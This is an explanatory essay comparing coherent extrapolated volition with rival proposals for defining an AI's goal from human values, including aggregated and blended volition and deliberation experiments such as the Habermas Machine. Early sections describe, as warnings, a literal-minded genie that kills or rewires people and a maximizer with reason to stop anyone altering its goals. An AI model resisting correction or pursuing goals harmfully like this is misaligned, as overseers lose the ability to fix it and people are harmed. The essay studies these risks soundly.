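# Alternatives to Coherent Extrapolated Volition: Other Ways to Define Idealized Human Values as an AI's Goal

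## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes, and the objections its rivals try to meet

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal people should give a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI would pursue what humanity would want, where its wishes agree, if people knew more, thought faster and had grown further together. The proposal specifies the AI's goal but leaves aside the engineering problem of getting a machine to pursue any goal at all. Yudkowsky (2004) thought the engineering was harder, but that a project could fail just as easily on the choice of goal. Several later writers agreed that the goal should come from human values but disagreed about how to derive it.

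### Why describe values instead of listing them

The obvious way to give an AI human values is to write them down. Discussions of the problem usually assume that the AI's goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome so that the AI can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make that assumption and consider what would happen if a powerful agent enforced a familiar moral theory. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will accept any consistent set of moral principles and enforce it throughout the universe forever. The genie has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. Told to maximize pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the best possible moment. Told to minimize human suffering, it would painlessly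 kill everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it would rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than building a world that meets the desires they have. Muehlhauser and Helm offer these cases to prompt intuitions, not to predict exactly what such a machine would do.

Yudkowsky had put the same worry in a more structural form. Suppose that what people care about is a sum,

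U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is an outcome and each term stands for one human drive (the number 245 is only illustrative). A designer who writes ten commandments into the AI gives it, at best,

V(x) = V₁(x) + … + V₁₀(x),

where each V is a rough copy of the matching U. The copies will be wrong in places. The larger trouble is that nothing in V corresponds to the other 235 terms. If liberty is among them, the AI will trade away any amount of it for the slightest gain in safety. Yudkowsky granted that human psychology does not run on a utility function, so the formula is itself a simplification. But the omission would be permanent, because an agent that maximizes a fixed function has reason to stop anyone from altering that function.

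People disagree about how much a small error would matter. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, compares values to a phone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong. The guide acknowledges that how closely values resemble phone numbers is controversial.

Indirect normativity means giving an AI a procedure or description that determines its values, instead of listing the values. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Yudkowsky's later restatement of CEV, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates the approach with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither will let the other program a figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise figure, but they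 could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by rules they share and reaches its own answer. Yudkowsky hopes that people who disagree about what is good could settle on a procedure in the same way. The analogy is weakest on a point CEV depends on, because the electron has a mass whatever anyone thinks, while critics doubt that humanity has a set of idealized wishes to discover.

### Fred's diamond, and Fred and Steve

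Yudkowsky's central distinction is between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. To extrapolate a volition, the AI takes a model of a person's mind, changes it in specified ways (here by adding the diamond's location) and works out what the changed person would choose.

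CEV involves four hypothetical changes to people. They would know more. They would think faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better, such as finding a simpler solution after another week's thought. They would be "more the people we wished we were", so their wishes about their own character count. They would also have "grown up farther together", so the model has to include people's influence on each other, since nobody develops in isolation.

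Fred's wish to be a different sort of person decides the harder example, in which he plans to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and that somebody needs to stop him. Suppose an AI could inspect Fred's mind. It finds that Fred hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred would stop believing in celestial beings once he learned that they were a myth, but his desire to be free of hatred would remain and grow stronger over the years. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred rejects the plan and is horrified by his earlier self. Killing Steve is therefore not part of Fred's volition, and an AI would not serve Fred by helping him do it.

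The result depends on what Fred already believes and whom he wishes to become, not on any rule against murder, so a Fred who was at peace with his hatred might come out differently. Yudkowsky accepted the same consequence for humanity. He called it a real possibility that a selfish majority would, even after extrapolation, favor rules that the rest found monstrous, such as permission to create sentient beings and torture them. He refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure because the programmers would then be ruling the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the outcome and answers yes or no.

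Yudkowsky also defined an extrapolation's distance as how far it strays from the actual person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the result. At medium distance, where Yudkowsky places the Steve case, Fred would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, he could not understand the result at all. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. Yudkowsky thought that people should normally act on a friend's behalf only at short distance, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good.

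### What "coherent" requires

In Yudkowsky's 2004 account, wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, have little muddle or spread, and face no strong disagreement. A firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky thought that steering humanity into one narrow future should take a great deal of agreement, while keeping it out of one narrow disaster should take much less. As an example, he imagined an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

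Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI should act on the wishes people would share on reflection and not on those where they would still disagree. Arbital gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. If the AI found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted it to consult a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

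He revised part of this within two days of writing it and left both versions in the paper. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence suited a world that people might choose to live in, but might be harmful in a starting procedure, because a rule that demands compromise is very hard to remove by compromise. He kept CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that humanity's extrapolated volition could replace with a better one, or with something that is not an AI. On Arbital he goes further and treats CEV as unsuitable for a first attempt at advanced AI. He thinks a project should begin with a more limited system that removes the immediate danger, and that the parties could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

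Yudkowsky also holds a moral theory, set out in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, in which the question "What is right?" is about one's extrapolated volition. CEV is a separate proposal for an AI's goal, and a person could accept it while rejecting the theory.

### Five standard objections

Yudkowsky's own paper contains early versions of several of these.

1. People's extrapolated wishes may not converge. Readers put this to Yudkowsky so often that he included it among his frequently asked questions, and he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense. An AI that acts only on agreement would then have little or nothing to do.

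2. The procedure contains free choices that change the result. Yudkowsky raised this himself: different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each of them best by its own standard. He also left open how far to extrapolate and in what order to carry out the steps.

3. A person may reject what they "would" want as having no authority over them. The philosopher Connie Rosati made the objection before CEV existed, against theories that define a person's good as what she would want with full information; Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, holds, in the summary by Norlin (1995), that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A much better informed version of her might care about other things.

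4. Nobody can compute the definition or tie it to real people. Yudkowsky's questioners asked how one would extrapolate a mind at all, and whether a model detailed enough to do so would itself be a person. He answered that approximate predictions might be enough, but on Arbital he concedes that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and already laden with values.

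5. Someone must decide whose values count. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate view, so that the designers' decisions about whom to include and how to combine them partly determine the answer. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people could manipulate those aggregate values in order to bias the AI.

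### Five choices in any specification

Baum's 2020 paper divides the designers' task into three decisions: standing (who is included), measurement (how to find out their values) and aggregation (how to combine them). CEV and its rivals also differ in how they improve on the values they start from and in what the AI does at the end, so a comparison has to cover those two decisions as well.

| Choice | CEV's answer |
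|---|---|
| Whose minds? | All human beings now alive |
| What does the AI read from them? | A model of each mind, as detailed as necessary, including its wishes about itself |
| How does it idealize what it reads? | More knowledge, faster thought, growth towards the person one wishes to be, development alongside others |
| How does it combine people? | By looking for strong agreement, with objections counting for more than proposals |
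| What does it do with the result? | Acts where wishes cohere, leaves other matters open, and replaces the procedure itself if humanity's volition favors that |

The question of whose minds count shows why designers cannot put these choices off. On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends counting living humans because this is a simple boundary that takes in everyone in the current political process. If it would be right to include animals or the dead, he argues, the extrapolated wishes of the living can include them later. A commenter on the same page doubts that the boundary is so natural and lists other candidates: all humans who have ever lived, future generations, or the living in proportion to their present influence. Baum answers the idea of including others later with the history of voting rights. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them,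 so the outcome depended on who already had a say. About a quarter of all people are under fifteen, so even the decision about children affects a great many people before the AI has learned anything.

The choices also constrain one another. If a designer idealizes people's values only a little, people can recognize the result as their own, which eases Rosati's objection, but mistakes like Fred's about the box and hatreds like his for Steve remain. Idealizing more removes more of the mistakes but makes the result harder for the actual person to accept.

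### The rival proposals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition, which combines the goals and beliefs that people have now. Under coherent blended volition, people reach agreement themselves. In Paul Christiano's 2012 formalization, a simulated person reflects in a hypothetical setting and decides the goal. Later constructions rely on delegated judgment, or on the answer someone would have given to a counterfactual question. In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku tries to compute a person's values from the brain's decision procedure. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda aims to synthesize one person's preferences from many small comparisons that the person makes in thought. Some writers would set as the target whatever people would accept under stated conditions of fairness, information or bargaining.

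## Coherent aggregated volition: combining the values people have now

Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) combines the goals and beliefs people hold today into one consistent set that is close to all of them. It omits CEV's extrapolation step. Ben Goertzel, who works on OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, proposed CAV in a 2010 blog post, *Coherent Aggregated Volition*.

Goertzel had doubted the forecasting step for some years. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), he supposed that minds of superhuman intelligence settle into a few possible end states, and that a person's surroundings decide which one that person reaches. An AI would then have to choose the end state that most people reach across all plausible surroundings, and he did not trust that method to settle the future. At the time, he suggested keeping the forecast but having living people review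 each result. Humanity would study the first machine's result, a second machine would extrapolate the wishes of the humanity that had studied it, and so on until successive results agreed. He offered the scheme for amusement, not as a solution. By 2010 he had dropped extrapolation altogether.

### Fred and Susie

Goertzel objects to how Yudkowsky uses the word "volition". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, but killing Steve is not part of his volition. Goertzel uses the word for roughly what a person chooses, so for him it is. He rewrote the story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred decides to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. An AI looks into his mind and finds that he thinks sex appeal is never a proper reason to marry, that he hopes to become a celestial being who feels no lust, and that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his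 mother. If the AI models a Fred without that attraction, he rejects the marriage and is disgusted with his earlier self. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie, though in Goertzel's sense it does. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that told him such a thing and then imposed it on him, and he supposes most people would be too.

The example is effective because people are glad to see a murder prevented but resent interference in a marriage. It is a weaker objection to CEV than it first seems. Yudkowsky concluded only that killing Steve would not be helping Fred, which gives an AI a reason to withhold help but not necessarily a reason to stop him. CEV also acts only where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree, and they are unlikely to agree about Fred's wedding, except perhaps that people should choose their own spouses. The objection is stronger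 against an AI that serves Fred alone and arranges his life around its forecast.

Goertzel is also uneasy because part of being Fred is discovering for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way. An AI that reaches this conclusion first and shapes Fred's world to fit it takes that discovery away from him. CEV would let Fred find out for himself if the extrapolated Fred wanted that, but the AI would have to predict this correctly too.

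### Goals and beliefs together

The unit of CAV is the "gobs", Goertzel's short form of "goal and belief set". He keeps the two together because people state their goals in terms that depend on their beliefs. For example, someone who wants to fund a medical treatment usually believes that it works. A person may hold several gobses to different degrees, and none of them has to be consistent. A "gobs metric" measures the distance between two gobses. People may disagree about the metric too, though Goertzel expects them to disagree less about it than about their goals and beliefs.

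CAV then searches for the gobs that does best on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness (how briefly one can describe it), average similarity to the gobses in the population, and the amount of evidence for its beliefs. Goertzel stated this in words. As a weighted sum, the score of a candidate gobs G is

F(G) = w₁ · Consistency(G) + w₂ · Compactness(G) − w₃ · D(G) + w₄ · Evidence(G),

where the w's are weights and D(G) is the average distance from G to the gobses G₁, …, G_N of N people:

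D(G) = [ (d(G, G₁)ᵏ + … + d(G, G_N)ᵏ) / N ]^(1/k).

Here d is the gobs metric, and the power k fixes the type of average.

Goertzel notes that designers must still choose the type of average, the model of computation that measures compactness, the logic that tests consistency, the way to measure evidence and the search algorithm. They must also decide how to trade off the criteria. They could use weights, as above, or look for a Pareto optimum, a candidate that no other candidate beats on one criterion without doing worse on another.

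Even the type of average can change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes three friends planning a birthday. Two want to buy a book and pay for a dinner, and the other wants to do neither. If the group does both, the friends' distances from the outcome are 0, 0 and 2; if it does only one, they are 1, 1 and 1. Adding up the distances (k = 1) favors doing both, with a total of 2 instead of 3. Adding up their squares (k = 2) favors doing only one, with a total of 3 instead of 4. A higher power gives more protection to the person who would lose most.

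The population could help choose the metric. Goertzel suggests searching for one that is compact and close on average to the metrics people already use. That search needs its own measure of distance between metrics, and for this he settles on a default that somebody has to pick.

Goertzel calls the free parameters "a feature not a bug". He argues that CAV gives people a family of acceptable goal systems to debate, and that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone defined it as precisely. He is probably right about CEV, since Yudkowsky had the same worry about his own definition. But Goertzel also expects different groups to favor different settings, which would produce different results. A group that knows which setting yields the goals it wants has a reason to argue for that setting on other grounds, which is close to the manipulation Baum warns of.

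### Three people and a treatment

A small example illustrates the criteria. Let p be the belief that a treatment is safe, q the belief that people need it, and r the goal of funding it. A set of these is consistent if it includes r exactly when it includes both p and q. Ann accepts all three. Bob thinks the treatment is safe but not needed, and Carla thinks it is needed but unsafe, so neither wants to fund it. Each person's set is consistent.

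If they vote on each item separately, they accept p and q and reject r, each by two to one. As a group, they hold that the treatment is safe, that people need it and that nobody should fund it. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the same pattern among judges, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the doctrinal paradox.

CAV compares whole sets instead. The simplest metric counts the items on which two sets differ.

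| Candidate (p, q, r) | Consistent? | Distance from Ann, Bob, Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | yes | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| true, false, false | yes | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| false, true, false | yes | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| false, false, false | yes | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| true, true, false | no | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Among the consistent sets, the three people's own views tie. Changing the type of average does not break the tie, because all three have the same distances in a different order. While every item counts equally, only evidence or compactness can break it. If trials show that the treatment is safe and surveys show that people need it, the AI chooses Ann's set and funds the treatment. If the surveys find no need, it chooses Bob's set. Compactness is a worse way to break the tie, because one set may have a shorter description than another only because of the programming language the designers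 chose.

Evidence adds information from outside the group. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) draws a related distinction for decisions that are factually right or wrong, matching distance-based procedures to group-internal decisions and a Bayesian analysis to group-external ones. CAV combines both kinds of consideration in a single score. That works well for p and q, but evidence can support r only through them. Where people share the facts and still want different things, the evidence term contributes nothing.

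The choice of metric can also determine the outcome before anyone looks at evidence. If a difference over the goal counts twice as much as a difference over a belief, Ann's set has a total distance of 6 and Bob's and Carla's have 5 each, so the treatment gets no money. If it counts half as much, Ann's total is 3 and the others have 3.5 each, so the treatment gets funded.

Another difficulty, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the inconsistent majority view is closer to the three people's views than any consistent view is. Consistency is one of four criteria in Goertzel's list, so a designer who gives it a low weight could end up with an AI that believes the treatment is safe and needed but aims not to fund it. That designer would do better to require every candidate to be consistent, as the methods in the encyclopedia entry do. Even then, according to the entry, choosing the nearest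 set does not always produce a unique result.

### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Goertzel gives one piece of experimental evidence against CEV. He ran PLN, a probabilistic reasoning system, on inconsistent sets of beliefs. The procedure replaced one belief with another that fit the rest better, then repeated this with other beliefs. Sometimes it ended with a set very different from the original, even when a consistent set was close to the original. He concluded that step-by-step refinement is not always a good way to get from inconsistent beliefs to nearby consistent ones. He gives no figures, and he grants that the procedure is not exactly the same as CEV.

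A chain of beliefs shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of five beliefs implies the next, and that someone accepts the first but denies the other four. Dropping the first belief restores consistency with one change, and the person then rejects all five. A procedure that always fixes an inconsistency by changing the later belief will make the person accept the second, which is inconsistent with denying the third, and so on. After four changes, the person accepts all five.

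This counts against CEV only if CEV should aim for a result near the starting point and extrapolating a person resembles repairing beliefs one by one. CAV does aim for a nearby result, since similarity is one of its criteria, but CEV models a person who learns and changes, and Fred may be right to end up far from where he began. Extrapolation does resemble repairing beliefs to some extent, because an AI that adds knowledge, speeds up thought and strengthens the person's wish to be better has to do these things in some order, and the order may affect the endpoint.

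Yudkowsky's safeguards cover such cases. If different routes lead to different results, the extrapolation has a large spread, which counts against acting on it. His notion of distance also covers how far an extrapolation has proceeded "by firm steps". These safeguards work only if the AI tries many routes, because an AI that followed a single route would see no spread and could confidently report a remote result. So Goertzel's observation is a good reason to check an extrapolation by several routes, but it does not show that extrapolating is mistaken.

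### What the AI inherits

Goertzel set CAV against five properties that Roko Mijic, who had recently written about CEV, thought desirable in a superintelligence.

| Mijic's property | What it requires | CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-algorithm | The AI gets most of its goals from human minds while it runs, not from programmers beforehand | Meets it |
| Factually correct beliefs | The AI corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs | Meets it in part, by giving weight to evidence |
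| Singleton | There is only one superintelligence, and it takes control of the whole future | Leaves it open |
| Reflection | Individuals or groups revise their preferences by reflecting on them, as in the philosopher John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium" | Lacks it in the basic version |
| Preference aggregation | The AI combines the preferences of a whole group | Meets it |

The proposal deliberately corrects false beliefs only in part. Goertzel thinks it is hard to tell how someone whose goals have grown up around a false belief would react to the truth, especially as the reaction depends on how everyone else reacts. He therefore wants a bias toward correct beliefs that does not override people's attitudes in every case, so that the AI does not have to make this uncertain prediction. However, a false belief held by nearly everyone can score higher on similarity than a true one, and the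 goals based on it are then kept as well.

Prejudice is a more serious problem than error because it may not rest on any belief that evidence could correct. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, imagine Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. CEV would exclude the desire because Bob aspires to be nonviolent, whereas CAV would exclude it because few people share it and it does not fit the most compact and consistent account of human values. But if most people hated Martians, CAV's similarity criterion would favor the hatred, and an account of human values that included it could still be consistent.

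A contributor to *A review of proposals toward safe AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made this objection in harsher terms. The contributor said that CAV takes in people's "death-to-outgroups" wishes unmodified, because it replaces CEV's extrapolation with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This describes CAV's inputs more accurately than its output. A wish to expel a minority because it spreads disease loses support if the evidence shows that it does not, just as funding the treatment loses support if nobody needs it. But a wish simply to be rid of the minority keeps its support. Another participant asked how anyone knows that CEV would remove such wishes, and the critic conceded that some ways of extrapolating probably would and others would not. CEV at least has a step that could remove hatred, though nobody has shown that it would.

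CAV can also neglect a minority that nobody hates, because average similarity does not measure how much each person cares. Ed Porter, commenting on Goertzel's post, pointed out that people commonly think it fair for a minority's strong desire to sometimes outweigh a weaker, opposing desire of the majority. Yudkowsky's account of coherence includes this principle. Goertzel agreed that the point was important and left it for a fuller treatment.

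Goertzel suggested partly making up for CAV's lack of reflection by measuring similarity to the gobses people display "when in a reflective frame of mind". This would exclude views that people hold only in a rage or a mania. He admitted that it falls far short of the reflection in CEV. It would not exclude Fred's explanation for killing Steve, for example, because Fred believes it even when calm. Goertzel also suggested teaching people to reflect on their goals and beliefs before running CAV, which would improve the inputs without changing the procedure.

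He accepted that CAV would probably inherit more of the bad in humanity than CEV would, in exchange for a system that summarizes people as they are and then changes along with them. Changing with them is important because a summary made only once would preserve the prejudices of its time.

In 2020 Goertzel gave a reason to doubt CAV's demand for consistency, although he was writing about how an AI's values might develop and not about CAV. A developing mind with limited resources keeps meeting new values. The most coherent system it can find for its present values may be incompatible with the most coherent system it could find once the new ones arrive, so some incoherence now may help it become coherent later. He compared this to chess, where a player who counts pieces too early may do worse than one who keeps options open. By coherence he meant roughly that the best trade-offs for a whole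 are made up of the best trade-offs for its parts, which differs from logical consistency. The argument is a sketch, and he said the mathematics was still undeveloped. If it holds for humanity, though, a designer who weights consistency and compactness heavily might discard conflicts that people would later have found useful.

### Has anyone built it?

Goertzel thought that researchers could already prototype CAV in 2010 with OpenCog agents, or with simple agents whose goals and beliefs are statements in logic. The treatment example can be worked by hand because its three yes-or-no items give only eight candidate sets, but each further item doubles the number, and 300 items give about 10⁹⁰. Applying CAV to humanity would also require reading everyone's goals and beliefs, and Goertzel was counting on brain scanning for that. Tim Tyler, another commenter, asked what would happen if intelligent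 machines came before the scanners. Goertzel answered that an AI with a general aim of pleasing people might develop the scanners itself. As Tyler replied, that assumes a solution to the problem that CAV is supposed to solve.

No published prototype appears to exist, and LessWrong's summary of the idea still describes one as something for the foreseeable future. Work on OpenCog took other routes. Goertzel and Pitt report that they gave their agents in virtual worlds goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and that they did not choose these goals to make the agents friendly to humans. In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel gave a provisional list of top-level goals for an advanced system, starting with joy. He took the first four from his own books on ethics. His later *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like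 Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values in earnest if people teach it those values through interaction while its intelligence rises toward the human level.

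## Coherent blended volition: agreement reached by people themselves

Coherent blended volition (CBV) is Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 version of coherent aggregated volition (CAV). People with opposing views would talk until they reached a combined set of values that all could accept, and the AI would take its goals from that set. Goertzel and Pitt changed the name because "aggregated" made it too easy to think Goertzel wanted to average everyone's views.

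The misreading was natural because average similarity is one of CAV's four criteria, but CAV averages the distances between views, not the views themselves. In the example of the three people and the treatment, the set it chose was one person's own. The proposal also changed with the new name. A CAV candidate wins on its score even if nobody agrees to it, whereas a blend fails if the people concerned do not accept it.

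### What counts as a blend

The term comes from the theory of conceptual blending, which Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner set out in *The Way We Think* (2002). In this theory, a person forms a new concept by carefully choosing which key aspects of existing ones to combine, so that the result resembles each source but makes sense as a whole. This selection makes blending different from averaging. A houseboat, for example, keeps the bedrooms of a house and the hull of a boat, but drops the foundations and the cargo hold.

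Views can blend in a similar way. Ann wants to fund the treatment, Bob thinks nobody needs it, and Carla thinks it is unsafe. They might agree to pay for a safety trial in the region that reports the greatest need, and to extend the treatment only if the trial goes well. Ann gets some funding, Carla gets her safety test, and Bob limits the spending to a place with some evidence of need. CAV could not have found this plan, because it is not one of the eight combinations of its three yes-or-no items.

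Goertzel and Pitt add an acceptance condition: everybody has to agree that the blend captures enough of the essence of their own view. In symbols, which they do not use, a blend B is acceptable when

eᵢ(B) ≥ tᵢ for every person i,

where eᵢ(B) is how much of the essence of person i's view survives in B, and tᵢ is how much that person considers enough. Each person judges both quantities, so nobody else can tell them that their view has survived. In one place, Goertzel and Pitt ask only that the parties agree "to some extent". LessWrong's summary of the idea goes further than they did and describes a solution with which no human would disagree.

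### People do the extrapolating

In CEV, a program works out what people would want and where their wishes agree, while in CBV people do this themselves, with technology to help them talk. Goertzel and Pitt expect the discussion to involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation. People who argue with opponents for a long time learn facts, think further and influence one another, which are three of the changes that CEV would simulate. Goertzel had complained that CEV could take away Fred's chance to discover his own mind, and CBV leaves that discovery to Fred. However, Fred may finish the discussion still holding a hatred that would have faded after twenty years of reflection.

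Goertzel and Pitt argue that settling CEV's free choices would take subtle human judgments that nobody could make rigorous. They think it is better for people to define human values together than to hand the task to a machine, and they expect good tools for discussion to arrive sooner than software that can extrapolate minds. They also see no strong basis for believing that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge. CBV could still work without that convergence, even among present, less-informed people, because people can accept the same plan while still wanting different things.

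Goertzel and Pitt considered the internet of 2012 badly suited to reaching this kind of agreement. People sought out others who shared their interests, short messages left no room for difficult ideas, and search engines showed users a comfortable version of the world. They preferred a method that Adam Kahane describes in *Solving Tough Problems* (2004), which facilitators used in South Africa as apartheid ended. Opponents explore possible futures together in great detail. They form emotional bonds, become less fixed in their abstract positions as they discuss concrete cases, and develop ideas that neither side would have had alone. Online, a moderator would remove insults so that people felt safe to speak openly, and an AI might eventually moderate discussions between large groups.

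Another option is the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarizes them, and the experts respond in further rounds. Goertzel and Pitt suggest using an AI as the facilitator. It could handle many more experts than a person could and select participants whose views diverge. They also imagine that an AI might settle routine questions from profiles of people's beliefs and call for deeper discussion where people disagree.

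An AI that selects the participants, summarizes their views and decides which questions are contentious strongly influences the result. The suggestion is also circular, because it assumes a vastly intelligent AI to facilitate the discussion that is supposed to supply the goals of the first very powerful systems. A less capable facilitator would avoid this problem but could not manage a discussion among billions of people.

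### What the proposal leaves open

Goertzel and Pitt want a blend that is compact, elegant and harmonious, but they never define what makes a blend good or give a way to choose among the several that may meet the acceptance condition. A vague text meets the condition easily. For example, nearly everyone could find their own view in "do what is right", but that would give an AI no guidance.

The proposal also has no rule for people who refuse. If everyone must accept, a single person can block the result, and anyone who realizes this can gain by claiming to need more than they do, which amounts to raising tᵢ. If the others may go ahead without that person, the condition no longer protects minorities, who most need it. The proposal also has no rule for what the AI should do in the meantime.

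People not yet born cannot take part in CBV. CEV could still include them if the extrapolated wishes of the living favored it, but CBV uses only the wishes that participants reach in discussion. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, replied to Goertzel and Pitt with a similar ethics of negotiation and warned that negotiators may all agree to something that abuses people who are absent. Cox advises negotiators to consider the people who are absent, but those people cannot enforce this.

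### The Habermas Machine

Nobody has designed an experiment to test CBV, but several teams have asked people with opposing views whether they would accept a text that someone else had put together from those views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a mediator at Google DeepMind, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under idealized conditions will reach agreement.

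The procedure resembles the Delphi method. Members of a small group, usually five people, each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election based on these rankings picks the drafts that the group sees. The members rank them and write private critiques of the winner. The system drafts new statements in response to the critiques, and the members rank those too. They then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

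The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online platform.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's statement against one by a group member whom the researchers paid to mediate | 439 | People preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Revised statement against initial statement | 1,692 | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
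| Revision with the critiques against revision without them | 245 | People ranked the revision with critiques higher |
| Positions before and after AI mediation | 1,692 | Group agreement rose by about 8 points |
| Positions before and after people rated each other's opinions, with no mediator | 372 | No change |
| AI mediation in a representative sample | 200 | Similar endorsement and a similar rise in agreement |

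The 56% is the least important of these results for CBV, though it drew much of the attention. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements never went through a round of critique. The AI's statements were also longer, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no different in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority view. An exploratory analysis found that people's positions also converged in rounds that the human mediator won. CBV depends on mediation working, whoever the mediator is, and this is modest evidence that it can.

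Group agreement is measured as the share of people on one side of a question minus the share on the other. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. If nobody is neutral, the average gain of 8 points equals a net shift of one person to the majority side in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In about 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

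The treatment of minorities bears most directly on the acceptance condition. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimated from the text that they had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Objections changed the text, and people preferred the revised version. But opinion still drifted toward the majority, whose side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

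Endorsing a statement is also different from agreeing on a goal. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is useful in a public consultation, but an AI cannot derive a goal from a fair account of why three people want a lower voting age and two do not.

### Stakes, time and contact

No law or budget depended on the participants' statements, so they had little reason to hold out for more, as people might if the text were going to direct a powerful AI. The researchers had also vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments.

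The researchers measured positions immediately before and after the discussions. The 200 people in the representative sample met for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023, but they discussed different questions each week, so the design did not show whether a shift lasted. The researchers found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions. The share who favored reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which citizens' assemblies normally include.

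The participants also never spoke to one another, because each dealt privately with the mediator. This avoided social pressure but also prevented the emotional bonds that Goertzel and Pitt hoped for. The comparison without a mediator does not test their idea of moderated exchange either, since those people only read and rated each other's written opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM site, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should enhance the human and relational side of deliberation. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), members of the original team leave open whether people need such relationships to accept a proposal over the long term.

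### Values and constitutions

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to blend people's values rather than their positions on policy. They recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests and considered how a chatbot should answer it. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

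The language model GPT-4 interviewed each participant. If someone offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. By the end, 97% of participants had a "values card" listing what they paid attention to. GPT-4 then wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one card's value to another's, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

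The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more weight when highly ranked values lead to it. On the abortion question, they tracked one value from someone with relevant experience, which rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a plain vote count. This is only one case, but it suggests how a group might recognize insight that few of its members have.

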